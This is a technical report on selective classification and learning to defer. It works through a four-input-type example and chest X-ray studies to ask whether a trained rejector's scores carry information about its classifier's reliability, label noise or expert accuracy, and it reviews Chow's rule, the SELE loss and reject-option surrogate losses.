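# What Rejectors Learn: Selective Classification, Learning to Defer, and Whether a Trained Rejector Represents Its Model's Reliability

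## What is a rejector, and what could it represent?

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, for example "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. A rejector is a second function, learned from data, that determines for each input whether to use the classifier's label. When the rejector rejects an input, the system either gives no answer (abstention) or passes the input to an expert (deferral). The expert may be a person or another model, usually one that is more expensive to run.

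*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the idea of abstention to C. K. Chow's work in 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between error rate and rejection rate. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer" and argued that a refusal should depend on who decides next. For example, if a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment but the doctor who takes over is even worse at it, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

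A rejector's refusals could look sensible while depending on any of several different quantities, only some of which concern the model. Writers nonetheless often describe rejection in mental terms. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023), for example, describes a model that is "aware of the quality of its prediction" and can therefore decline to predict.

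### A chest X-ray reader

Radiology shows why anyone would want a rejector. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss software that would report normal X-rays by itself and leave the rest to radiologists. In the studies they cite, such software catches more than 99% of abnormal X-rays but clears only 28% to 67% of normal ones. One product, from Oxipit, has a European CE mark for this use, but British rules still require a human to sign every report.

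Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, trained rejectors for a chest X-ray classifier that they left unchanged. Their main dataset holds 324 images with radiologists' readings, and they used the 14 pathologies for which the classifier also gave an output. The classifier was right 92.0% of the time and the pooled radiologists 91.9%, though each did better on different pathologies. A rejector that chose between the two only matched the classifier's 92.0%. Adding a third option, a radiologist who had seen the classifier's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases deferred.

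For that rejector, a small neural network given only the name of the pathology did as well as one also given the classifier's output. A network with only that input can do no more than a lookup table that lists which reader to use for each of 14 pathologies. The table contains nothing about the individual image, but its entries depend on how often this classifier was right, so even a very crude rejector can hold some information about its model.

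To route more finely, a rejector would need to detect differences between individual cases, including how often the machine is right and, separately, how often the person is. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on X-rays from 920 patients, checking both against CT scans. In 47.7% of the cases of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), only the software detected the condition. In 24.8% of the cases of atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), only the physician did.

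### The quantities involved

In this report, x is an input, y is its true label, h is the classifier, r is the rejector and m is the expert's answer. The *label posterior* is a property of the data: the true probability of each label given the input. With two labels, 0 and 1, it can be written as a single number, η(x), the probability that y = 1 given x. If 95% of the X-rays identical to a given one come from patients with the disease, no classifier that uses only the image can be right on more than 95% of them.

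The *model correctness probability* is the probability, given the input, that this particular classifier is right. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call it the correctness posterior and derive it from the label posterior:

η_h(x) = η(x) if h(x) = 1, and η_h(x) = 1 − η(x) if h(x) = 0.

The *conditional risk* is the expected loss of a prediction given the input. Under 0-1 loss, which counts each error as 1 and each correct answer as 0, it equals 1 − η_h(x). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines it for any fixed classifier, however bad.

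*Expert accuracy at x* is the probability that m = y given the input. The expert may have information that the classifier lacks, such as the patient's history. This probability averages over that information because the rejector has to route the case without it.

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and *selective risk* is its average loss on those inputs. Neither is very informative alone, since a rejector can lower selective risk by accepting almost nothing.

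For deferral, Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the error of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y and r(x) = 1} ].

Here r(x) = 0 means that the classifier answers, and r(x) = 1 means that the expert does. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the data. Replacing the expert's error with a constant penalty c turns deferral into abstention. Similarly, Madras and colleagues proved that, for their own loss, rejection learning is deferral to an expert whose loss is the same on every input.

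This loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A small change in a network's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow. Researchers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth or convex stand-in. The *population optimum* of a loss is the function that would minimise it given unlimited data and no limit on the functions allowed. A surrogate has *consistency* if minimising it also minimises the true loss. This guarantee covers the decisions but not the meaning of the scores behind them, and it offers little assurance on small datasets. On their 324 images, Sun and colleagues got at best 94.4% from a rejector trained with a surrogate from the theoretical literature, against 97.5% from one trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification.

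A rejector can be trained in two ways. In *joint training*, the classifier and the rejector are trained together, so the classifier need not be accurate on inputs that the expert will handle. In *fixed-model training*, also called two-stage or post-hoc, developers train a rejector for a classifier that no longer changes. Hospitals will often have to use this method because the classifier belongs to a vendor. It also makes it easier to study what a rejector has learned about its model, because the model stays the same throughout.

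### Four input types

A small example makes these quantities concrete. There are four equally common types of input, and the classifier is fixed.

| Input type | Probability that the label is 1 | Classifier's answer | Probability that the classifier is right | Probability that the expert is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
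| D | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Without a rejector, the classifier is right 56.25% of the time and the expert 75%. On type D the labels are close to a coin toss, so no classifier could do much better. This classifier fails on type C even though the labels there are as clean as those of type A, the expert does well, and a classifier that answered 1 would be right 95% of the time.

Failures like type C occur in practice. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reported far worse performance on pneumothorax cases without a drain, which are the untreated and more urgent ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random disease-free one, so 0.5 is chance. *Look What the Probes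 Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) quotes the earlier result as 0.940 with drains and 0.770 without.

In a starker case, Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a network on images in which drains and disease mostly appeared together, then tested it on diseased images without drains and disease-free images with drains. It scored 0.23, much worse than guessing. Recalibrating its scores separately for images with and without a drain raised the score to 0.73 without changing the network's internal features, so those features already contained the diagnostic information, and the error was in how the classifier's final step used it.

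Other models have this weakness to very different degrees. In their own experiment, Pedersen and colleagues found that MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, scored only slightly higher on images with drains (0.840) than on images without them (0.812). They also found errors in the drain labels, so the exact gap is uncertain.

### What the output could carry

A rejector might produce only a *yes-or-no region*, accepting A and B and refusing C and D. A reader of that output learns only which side of the boundary an input falls on.

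The rejector's output might instead follow *how noisy the labels are*. A and C then tie as the cleanest types, followed by B and D. Label noise is a reasonable basis for caution when the classifier is good, but here it is harmful. If the rejector accepts the cleaner half of the inputs, A and C, the classifier is right on 50% of them, which is worse than having no rejector.

A deferral rejector could also track *how good the expert is*. It would then defer on B first because the expert is correct on B 90% of the time, and that ranking would contain no information about the classifier.

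The remaining candidate is *how often this classifier errs*. The order of acceptance is then A, B, D, C, and accepting the best half, A and B, gives 82.5% accuracy. Type C, which tied for first under label noise, is now last.

The field's terminology tends not to distinguish label noise from classifier error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses "ambiguity rejection" both for regions where the labels are unpredictable and for regions where the classifier's form is too simple to fit the truth. It treats novelty rejection, the refusal of inputs unlike the training data, as a separate category. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of uncertainty into randomness in nature and shortcomings of the model or its training data. Rejecting an input because of "uncertainty" could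 reflect either.

Real rejectors may also mix these contents, because good deferral requires combining information about the classifier and the expert. If the rejector that refuses types C and D, a sensible choice for abstention, passes those inputs to the expert, the system is right 73.75% of the time, slightly less often than the expert working alone. It does worse because the classifier still handles type B, where it is fairly good but the expert is better.

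### Why a partition can also be about reliability

It is tempting to ask whether a rejector tracks its model's reliability or merely partitions the inputs. For a fixed deterministic classifier this is a false choice. Once h is fixed, its answer depends only on x, and so does the probability that the answer is right. Any threshold on that probability divides the inputs into two regions. Franc and colleagues show that an optimal selection function for a fixed classifier can take this form, with a cut-off on conditional risk. In the example, a cut-off at 0.60 accepts A and B and refuses C and D. The result is a partition, and it is also coarse information about reliability. (If a classifier draws its answers at random, as language models often do, the input no longer settles which answer comes out, and a rejector can gain by taking the particular answer into account.)

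A threshold discards the differences in reliability within each region. The refused region doesn't show that the classifier is nearly always wrong on C and slightly better than a coin toss on D. Correctness probabilities of 0.99, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.58 for A to D would give the same two regions. It therefore matters how much information the rejector's score contains before anyone applies a threshold. A score that only ranks the types correctly, which Franc and colleagues call a proper uncertainty score, lets a hospital choose its coverage. If the score also gives the correctness probability for each type, the hospital can predict its error rate.

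Even when a rejector's numbers are accurate, we can't tell from them what it has learned about. The *model swap* helps with this. We replace the classifier with one that makes different errors and check whether the rejector's training target changes. If the new classifier answers 1 on all four types, the correctness probability on type C rises from 0.05 to 0.95, but the label posteriors and the expert's accuracy stay the same. The target therefore changes for a rejector trained to estimate the classifier's errors, but not for one trained to estimate label noise.

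The test must include a classifier with avoidable errors. The replacement in this example is the best possible classifier, so its chance of being right on each type equals the probability of the likelier label. Estimating its correctness is therefore the same task as estimating label noise, and no amount of data from it alone could separate the two. There is some reason to expect disappointing results with real systems, because *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no systematic advantage when a language model predicted its own correctness rather than another model's.

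What a rejector can represent also depends on the information it receives. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which uses no information from the classifier, from a dependent one, which uses the classifier's output or other properties, and an integrated one, which forms a single model with the classifier. They note that few researchers have used separated rejectors for ambiguity, probably because such a rejector has to replicate the classifier's behaviour without access to it. Gollakota and colleagues divide error predictors into more levels. Some receive only the prediction, others also receive the input, and others also receive a representation of the input, which can be internal (the activations the classifier computes while producing its answer) or external (from another model or a human expert). Internal activations add nothing in principle if the error predictor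 is powerful enough to recompute them from the input, but in practice it is usually much smaller than the classifier. External information can add something even to a powerful error predictor, since a doctor's observations, for example, may reveal errors that can't be detected from the X-ray alone.

The simplest option is to reject when the classifier's own confidence falls below a threshold. Mao reports that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue this is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. Type C shows the danger, because the threshold would accept an answer of 0 there if the classifier gave it with high confidence.

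Access to the classifier's answer also complicates the model swap. Suppose a rejector receives the classifier's answer along with the input, but has learned only that 95% of type C inputs have label 1. For these inputs, it can estimate that an answer of 1 has a 95% chance of being right and an answer of 0 has a 5% chance. Those estimates would still be correct after the swap without retraining, even though the rejector had learned only about the labels.

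## What does the best possible rejector compute?

A trained rejector approximates some ideal function. That function is easiest to find if we assume that the designer knows every probability in the problem exactly and can use any function of the input. The inputs the rejector should refuse then depend on whether the designer can also choose the classifier.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest case of abstention, each wrong answer has a loss of 1, each right answer a loss of 0 and each refusal a fixed loss of c. The expected loss is an average over inputs, and the decision at one input does not affect the loss at any other, so the designer can find the best decision for each x separately.

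Answering with label k gives an expected loss of 1 − P(y = k | x), and refusing gives c. The best answer is the most probable label, and its expected loss is

ρ*(x) = 1 − max_k P(y = k | x).

ρ*(x) is the lowest conditional risk that any classifier can achieve at x. The best policy, known as Chow's rule, is to refuse when ρ*(x) > c, and either choice will do when the two are equal. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives an equivalent rule, which rejects when the probability of error given the observation exceeds 1 − t, where the relative costs of errors and rejections determine t.

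Franc and colleagues state the rule for any loss function, replacing the probability of error with expected loss. Suppose that missing a disease has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For an X-ray with a 10% chance of disease, the expected loss is 1.0 for answering "no disease" and 0.9 for answering "disease". The rejector refuses this X-ray whenever the loss for refusing is below 0.9, even though "no disease" is 90% likely to be correct. The classifier that always gives the answer with the lowest expected loss is the *Bayes classifier*. Under 0-1 loss, which the rest of this section uses, it gives the most probable label.

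If the classifier is fixed, the designer can only accept or withhold its answer. The rejector should then compare the classifier's own conditional risk, ρ_h(x) = 1 − η_h(x), with c. In the four-type example, the two risks differ only on type C.

| Input type | Lowest achievable risk, ρ* | This classifier's risk, ρ_h |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 |

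The *joint optimum* is the best pair of classifier and rejector, and the *fixed-model optimum* is the best rejector for the classifier in the example. When each refusal counts as a loss of 0.25, the joint optimum refuses B and D, for an average loss of 0.15, while the fixed-model optimum also refuses C, for an average loss of 0.20.

The difference matters because attaching the wrong rejector can be worse than refusing every input. Refusing only B and D while keeping the original classifier gives an average loss of 0.375, because the classifier's answers on type C are accepted. Refusing every input would give an average loss of 0.25.

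### Fixing the risk or the coverage instead

A hospital may be unable to say how bad a refusal is compared with an error, especially if the losses from each are measured in different units. It could instead set a limit on selective risk and maximize coverage, which Franc and colleagues call the bounded-improvement model. Or it could set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk, which they call the bounded-abstention model. They credit both formulations to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek, who studied two-class problems and a restricted family of rules.

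Franc and colleagues prove that the general versions of these problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. An optimal system can always consist of the Bayes classifier and a selection rule with a single threshold α:

- accept x if its conditional risk is below α;
- refuse x if its conditional risk is above α;
- accept x with some fixed probability if its conditional risk equals α.

The result also holds for any fixed classifier, with ρ_h in place of ρ*. They prove that every optimal rule for a fixed risk limit or coverage must follow this pattern, except on sets of inputs with probability zero.

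For a coverage target, the best rejector accepts inputs in order of increasing risk. Suppose a rejector instead accepts a group of inputs with a risk of 0.4 and refuses an equally common group with a risk of 0.3. Swapping the two groups lowers the selective risk without changing coverage, so the original rejector was not optimal. Any other departure from the order allows a similar swap. At 50% coverage, the joint optimum accepts A and C, with 5% error, while the fixed-model optimum accepts A and B, with 17.5% error.

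With a limit on selective risk, the threshold usually lies above the limit. Safe inputs bring the average risk below the limit, which leaves room for some riskier ones, and accepting inputs in order of increasing risk again gives the most coverage. Suppose the limit is 10%. In the joint case, types A and C each have a risk of 5%, and adding all of type B would raise the average to 13.3%. Accepting a random half of the type B inputs brings the average to exactly 10%, with 62.5% coverage. The threshold is therefore type B's risk of 30%, three times the limit. With the fixed classifier, only type A has a risk below the limit, so the rejector can accept only a quarter of type B, and coverage is 31.25%.

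The random choice is necessary because type B inputs all have the same risk and make up a quarter of all inputs. If conditional risk varies continuously, so that no single value accounts for a noticeable share of inputs, the threshold alone is enough. With a fixed penalty for refusing, randomisation is never necessary, because accepting and refusing give the same expected loss at the threshold.

Calculating the threshold exactly would require the full distribution of the data, so in practice developers tune it on a sample. Franc and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv for choosing a threshold that keeps risk below a set limit, with a statistical guarantee.

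Choosing a cost, a risk limit or a coverage target changes the rejection threshold, but inputs are still ranked by conditional risk. This assumes that the rejector receives the same kind of data as the classifier. In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa study selection when some inputs come from a different source. The optimal selector then depends on a second quantity as well as conditional risk.

### Answers on refused inputs

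Classifiers other than the Bayes classifier can also be optimal in these problems. Franc and colleagues point out that predictions on refused inputs can be arbitrary, because they don't count towards selective risk. The same is true with a fixed refusal cost, because a refusal costs c whatever the classifier would have predicted.

A jointly optimal rejector's score may therefore not match its own classifier's error rate. At a refusal cost of 0.25, the joint optimum refuses type B, so its classifier could answer 0 there, and be right only 30% of the time, without changing the average loss of 0.15. If the rejector's score equals ρ* and the hospital raises the refusal cost to 0.35 without retraining, the system starts to accept type B, which has a score of 0.30, and the classifier is wrong on 70% of those inputs.

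The original decision to refuse B was correct for this classifier. In any jointly optimal pair, the rejector's decisions are correct for its classifier, because the classifier achieves the lowest possible risk on accepted inputs and its risk on refused inputs is at least ρ*, which is already too high. But a score equal to ρ* may not match that classifier's risk on refused inputs, and someone who moves the threshold relies on those values. Using the Bayes classifier on every input, including the refused ones, removes the problem.

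### Only the order matters

A selection rule with a threshold needs only a proper uncertainty score, one that ranks the inputs correctly. Formally, a function s is such a score for a classifier h if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

ρ_h(x) < ρ_h(x′) implies s(x) < s(x′).

Inputs with equal risk may receive different scores. In the example, the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A, B, D and C are proper for the fixed classifier, and so are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 500. With a suitable threshold, either set gives the same optimal selection as the true risks.

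Such a score is enough to meet a coverage target, but meeting a risk limit or refusing at a given cost also requires labelled examples to estimate how often the classifier errs at each point in the ranking. An optimal rejector can therefore contain a complete ranking of inputs by its classifier's reliability but no estimate of that reliability.

The most common score in practice is one minus the classifier's largest estimated label probability. A network trained with cross-entropy outputs these probabilities, and the score estimates the conditional risk. Franc and colleagues note that the score is proper if the estimated probabilities equal the true ones.

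*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Tests on classifying remote-sensing images supported the proposal.

Separate thresholds for each answer can help when a classifier is overconfident in only one of its two answers. Suppose the example's classifier reports a confidence of 0.95 on type A, 0.70 on B, 0.90 on C and 0.55 on D, and is nearly always wrong on C. A single threshold of 0.60 accepts A, B and C, with 43.3% error. The classifier answers 0 only on C, so requiring a confidence above 0.90 for that answer rejects C and lowers the error to 17.5%. If the classifier also gave correct answers of 0 with the same confidence, no confidence threshold could separate them from its errors.

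### Learning the order from a classifier's errors

Franc and colleagues propose two ways to learn a proper score for a fixed classifier. Both start by running the classifier on n labelled examples and recording its loss ℓ_i on each. Neither needs access to the classifier's internals or confidence.

The first method, *loss regression*, fits the score to the recorded losses by minimising the average of (ℓ_i − s(x_i))². At a given input x, the expected squared difference is

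Var(ℓ | x) + (ρ_h(x) − s(x))².

The score does not affect the variance, so the minimum is at s(x) = ρ_h(x). On type C, for example, the recorded loss is 1 on 95% of examples and 0 on the rest, so the best single number to predict is 0.95. With unlimited data, loss regression thus yields the error probability, which is more than a threshold rule needs.

The second method aims only at the order. Its starting point is the *risk-coverage curve*, which researchers draw by sorting the examples from least to most uncertain and calculating the selective risk at every possible coverage. The area under this curve is the average selective risk over all those coverages, so a lower area means a better ranking. It is hard to minimise directly because it depends on a sorted list. Franc and colleagues replace it with the SELE loss (short for "selective classifier learning"):

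SELE(s) = (1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j ℓ_i · 1{s(x_i) ≤ s(x_j)}.

The SELE loss counts each error once for every example with an equal or higher uncertainty score, so errors at the confident end of the ranking add much more to it than errors at the uncertain end. When no two examples share a score, the area under the risk-coverage curve lies between the SELE loss and twice the SELE loss.

If all inputs of the same type get the same score, ranking the types by the fixed classifier's errors gives the order A, B, D, C and an expected SELE loss of about 0.184. Ranking them by label noise gives A, C, B, D (with the tie between A and C broken in A's favour) and a loss of about 0.256. Minimising SELE therefore favours ranking by this classifier's errors over ranking by label noise.

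The formula still changes in jumps, so for training they replace the indicator with the smooth, convex function log(1 + exp(s(x_j) − s(x_i))). They prove that the population optimum of this version is also a proper uncertainty score, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability zero. This function depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change its value. A score learned this way therefore has no fixed zero point and can't be read as a probability of error.

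Two rejectors trained on the same errors from the same classifier can therefore support the same optimal decisions even though only one contains error probabilities. What a rejector learns depends on the loss as well as the data.

As a test, Franc and colleagues trained linear scores for several kinds of existing predictors, including logistic regression, support vector machines and gradient boosted trees. Comparing every pair of examples is slow on large datasets, so they computed the SELE loss within groups of about 500 examples. The scores consistently beat common baselines and did about as well as the best methods designed for particular types of model. Franc and colleagues present these experiments as a proof of concept. The proofs guarantee a correct ranking only if the data are unlimited, the family of functions contains a proper score, and the loss is minimized exactly, and real training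 meets none of these conditions.

### When an expert takes over

Deferral replaces the constant cost of refusal with the expert's own chance of error. The derivation again goes input by input. If the classifier answers, the lowest expected loss at x is ρ*(x). If the expert answers, the expected loss is 1 − P(m = y | x). Mozannar and Sontag conclude that the best classifier gives the most probable label, and that the best rejector defers when

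P(m = y | x) ≥ max_k P(y = k | x).

The system defers when the expert's accuracy on an input is at least the best accuracy any classifier could achieve on it. The proof chooses the classifier first, without reference to the rejector, because whenever the system doesn't defer, it should give the best answer available. The classifier's answers on deferred inputs again don't affect the system's loss.

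For a fixed classifier, the expert competes with that classifier and not with the best possible one. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the rule for a classifier h and an expert whose use adds a cost c. The system should defer when the classifier's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. Under 0-1 loss this becomes

P(m = y | x) − η_h(x) ≥ c.

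Here is how the two rules apply to the example when consulting the expert is free.

| Input type | Expert's accuracy | Best achievable accuracy | This classifier's accuracy | Joint optimum | Fixed-model optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | answer | answer |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | defer | defer |
| C | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 | answer | defer |
| D | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | answer | answer |

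The joint optimum is right 83.75% of the time and the fixed-model optimum 80%, compared with 75% for the expert alone. If each consultation carries a penalty of 0.25, the two optima no longer defer any of the same inputs. The joint optimum never defers, because the expert's greatest advantage over the best classifier is 0.20. The fixed-model optimum still defers on type C, where the expert's advantage over the fixed model is 0.75.

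A deferral rule can keep high-risk inputs and defer on lower-risk ones. No classifier can get below 45% error on type D, and the abstention rule with a cost of 0.25 refused it in both settings. Neither deferral rule sends D to the expert, because the expert is wrong even more often. Both rules defer on type B, which has a lower risk than D, so no threshold on conditional risk could reproduce either deferral region. Someone who took deferral as a sign that the classifier is unreliable would wrongly conclude that it is more reliable on D than on B.

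A graded deferral score can hide the classifier's reliability in the same way. Soen and colleagues imagine reweighting the data so that inputs on which the classifier does well become more common, then doing the same for the expert. In one version of their method, the ratio of the two reweighted distributions at x is proportional to

exp((η_h(x) − P(m = y | x)) / γ),

where γ is a constant that controls the strength of the reweighting. They prove that deferring when this ratio falls below a suitable threshold recovers the optimal rule for the fixed classifier. But the ratio contains only the difference between the two accuracies. A classifier that is right 70% of the time next to an expert at 90% produces the same value as a classifier at 30% next to an expert at 50%. An ideal score of this kind is enough for every deferral decision, at any consultation cost, and still doesn't determine how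 often the classifier is right.

The comparison also extends beyond a single expert. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that choose among several models with different running costs. Its target loss is the chosen model's error plus that model's cost. If the models are fixed and the router sees only the input, the best choice at each x is the model with the smallest sum of error probability and cost.

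### Where the classifier enters the target

The difference between the joint and fixed-model targets is a single term. A classifier's conditional risk is the sum of the risk that no classifier could avoid and the risk that a better classifier would have avoided:

ρ_h(x) = ρ*(x) + [max_k P(y = k | x) − η_h(x)].

In the example, the bracket is zero for types A, B and D and 0.90 for type C. Only the fixed-model target includes it. With unlimited capacity, the joint target does not depend on a particular classifier. For abstention it is a function of the label posterior and the refusal cost, and for deferral it is a function of the label posterior and the expert's accuracy.

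The model swap gives the same result. Replacing the example's classifier with one that answers 1 on every type changes the fixed-model target on type C from "defer" to "answer", while the formula for the joint target contains nothing to replace. This doesn't make the joint rejector's decisions wrong for its classifier, since the two are optimal together. It does mean that a designer could calculate those decisions before any classifier existed. (The result depends on unlimited capacity: if the classifier can't fit the most probable label everywhere, the best rejector has to allow for what it can fit.)

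Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, make a related criticism of the classical rule. They observe that the Bayes classifier is "not tied to any learning procedure", and they call the classical rule aleatoric, meaning that it responds only to randomness in the labels and ignores error from too little training data. Their alternative rejects an input when the *expected regret* is too high, where regret is the gap in loss between the learned predictor and the best possible one. Expected regret is a Bayesian estimate of the bracketed term, averaged over the truths that remain plausible given the training data.

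Their running example, which predicts a number instead of a label, shows how much the two criteria can differ. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, so nearly all of them lie between −3 and 3. The noise in the target has variance 0.1 + 0.04(x + 8)², which is smallest at x = −8. With squared loss and a refusal cost of 1, the classical rule answers only between about −12.7 and −3.3, so it refuses more than 99.9% of inputs. A predictor trained on ten examples has almost no training data in the range where the classical rule would answer. Expected regret grows with distance from the training data, so a rejector based on it tends to accept inputs near the examples, however noisy their targets are.

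A regret rule that used the true gap instead of the estimate would refuse type C and accept type D, where the classifier is wrong 45% of the time but no other classifier would do better. Chow's rule for the best classifier, at a rejection cost of 0.25, accepts type C and refuses type D. Chow's rule for the fixed classifier refuses both because it depends on the sum of the two terms, so even a rejector that reproduces it perfectly can't distinguish a bad classifier from noisy labels.

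## Must a consistent loss learn probabilities, or only where to draw the line?

To follow Chow's rule, a score only has to show whether the lowest achievable risk at an input exceeds the refusal cost, not by how much. Two consistent losses can therefore lead to the same decisions even if one produces a much more informative score.

The simplest cases have two labels and a single function f(x). The sign of f(x) gives the answer, and the system refuses when f(x) is within δ of zero. If we write label 0 as −1, the *margin* z = y·f(x) is positive when the sign is right and negative when it is wrong. Because f gives the answers, we don't need the fixed classifier from the four-type example. We need only the probabilities of label 1, which are 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.55 for A to D. At a refusal cost of 0.25, the best policy answers 1 on A and C and refuses on B and D.

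### A loss that learns only the regions

Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z). Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, made it steeper for negative margins:

φ(z) = 1 − az if z < 0,
φ(z) = 1 − z if 0 ≤ z < 1,
φ(z) = 0 if z ≥ 1,

where a = (1 − c)/c and c is the refusal cost. At c = 0.25, a is 3.

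The best score f for an input minimises the average loss over its two possible labels, ηφ(f) + (1 − η)φ(−f). The graph of this average is made of straight pieces that meet at −1, 0 and 1, so its minimum is at one of those points. Between 0 and 1 the average equals 1 + (3 − 4η)f, which slopes downwards only if η is above 0.75. On type A the slope is −0.8, so the average falls from 1 at f = 0 to 0.2 at f = 1. It rises again beyond 1 because 5% of type A inputs have the other label. On type B the slope is +0.2, and the average also rises as f moves below zero, so the best score is 0, as it is on type D. The best scores for types A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 1 and 0.

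The average surrogate loss at this optimum is 0.6. Multiplying it by c gives 0.15, which equals the average loss of the joint optimum under Chow's rule. Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that this equality always holds.

Types B and D get the same score, although label 1 is much more likely on B. If the hospital raises the refusal cost to 0.35, the system should start answering B but keep refusing D, and no threshold on these scores can separate the two. The developers would have to retrain with a new value of a. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues count this retraining as a drawback of the method in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection* (2019).

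A network trained on limited data will also output values between 0 and 1. Any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right decisions at the optimum, and Bartlett and Wegkamp show that 1/2 gives the tightest guarantee. But we learn little from the intermediate values. Scores of 0.3 and 0.8 are each optimal only if η is exactly 0.75, so the difference between them doesn't correspond to any difference in probability.

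### A loss that learns the log-odds

The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−z)). At an input with probability η of label 1, the slope of the average loss with respect to f is

1/(1 + exp(−f)) − η.

The slope is zero when f = log(η/(1 − η)), the *log-odds* of label 1. The optimum is 2.94 on A and C, 0.85 on B and 0.20 on D, and these values convert back to η = 0.95, 0.70 and 0.55.

At a refusal cost of 0.25, the correct threshold is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so the system answers on A and C, as it did with the reject-option hinge. At a cost of 0.35, the threshold drops to 0.62, so the system also answers on B without retraining.

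The extra information is all about the labels, so a model swap would leave it unchanged.

### The condition at the threshold

Yuan and Wegkamp (2010), in *Classification Methods with Reject Option Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, worked out exactly which convex losses are consistent for this problem. Writing φ′ for the slope of the loss, they require φ′ to exist at δ and −δ, φ′(δ) to be negative, and

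φ′(δ) / (φ′(δ) + φ′(−δ)) = c.

The condition makes δ the best score when η = 1 − c. For any larger η, the average loss is still falling at δ, so the best score is above δ. For any smaller η, the best score is below δ. By symmetry, −δ is the best score when η = c. The score therefore needs to correspond to the right probability only at the two rejection thresholds.

The following table gives the optimal scores for several losses at a refusal cost of 0.25.

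| Loss | Types A and C | Type B | Type D | Threshold δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject-option hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 | any value between 0 and 1 |
| Logistic | 2.94 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Exponential, exp(−z) | 1.47 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Squared, (1 − z)² | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

η can be recovered from the minimizers of the logistic, exponential and squared losses, on different scales, but the minimizer of the ordinary hinge loss gives only the more probable label. Wegkamp and Yuan (2011), in *Support vector machines with a reject option*, note that no positive threshold on the hinge minimizer gives the right rule, which is why the modified hinge was needed.

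A loss designed to estimate probabilities near the thresholds can still end up with a bare partition. Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues (2008), in *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option*, proposed a "double hinge" loss for this purpose. Manwani, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier*, give its formula as

max(H − (1 − c)z, H − cz, 0), with H = −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c).

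At c = 0.25, the double hinge's two sloping lines match the logistic loss in value and slope at the thresholds, which are margins of −1.10 and 1.10. But the double hinge is also the reject-option hinge with both axes rescaled. Its optimum on the four types is 2.25, 0, 2.25, 0.

Manwani and colleagues object that both hinge losses keep changing inside the refusal region, where the true loss is constant, and grow without limit on badly misclassified examples. They argue that this makes convex losses less robust to mislabelled data. Their own loss levels off in both places but is not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum.

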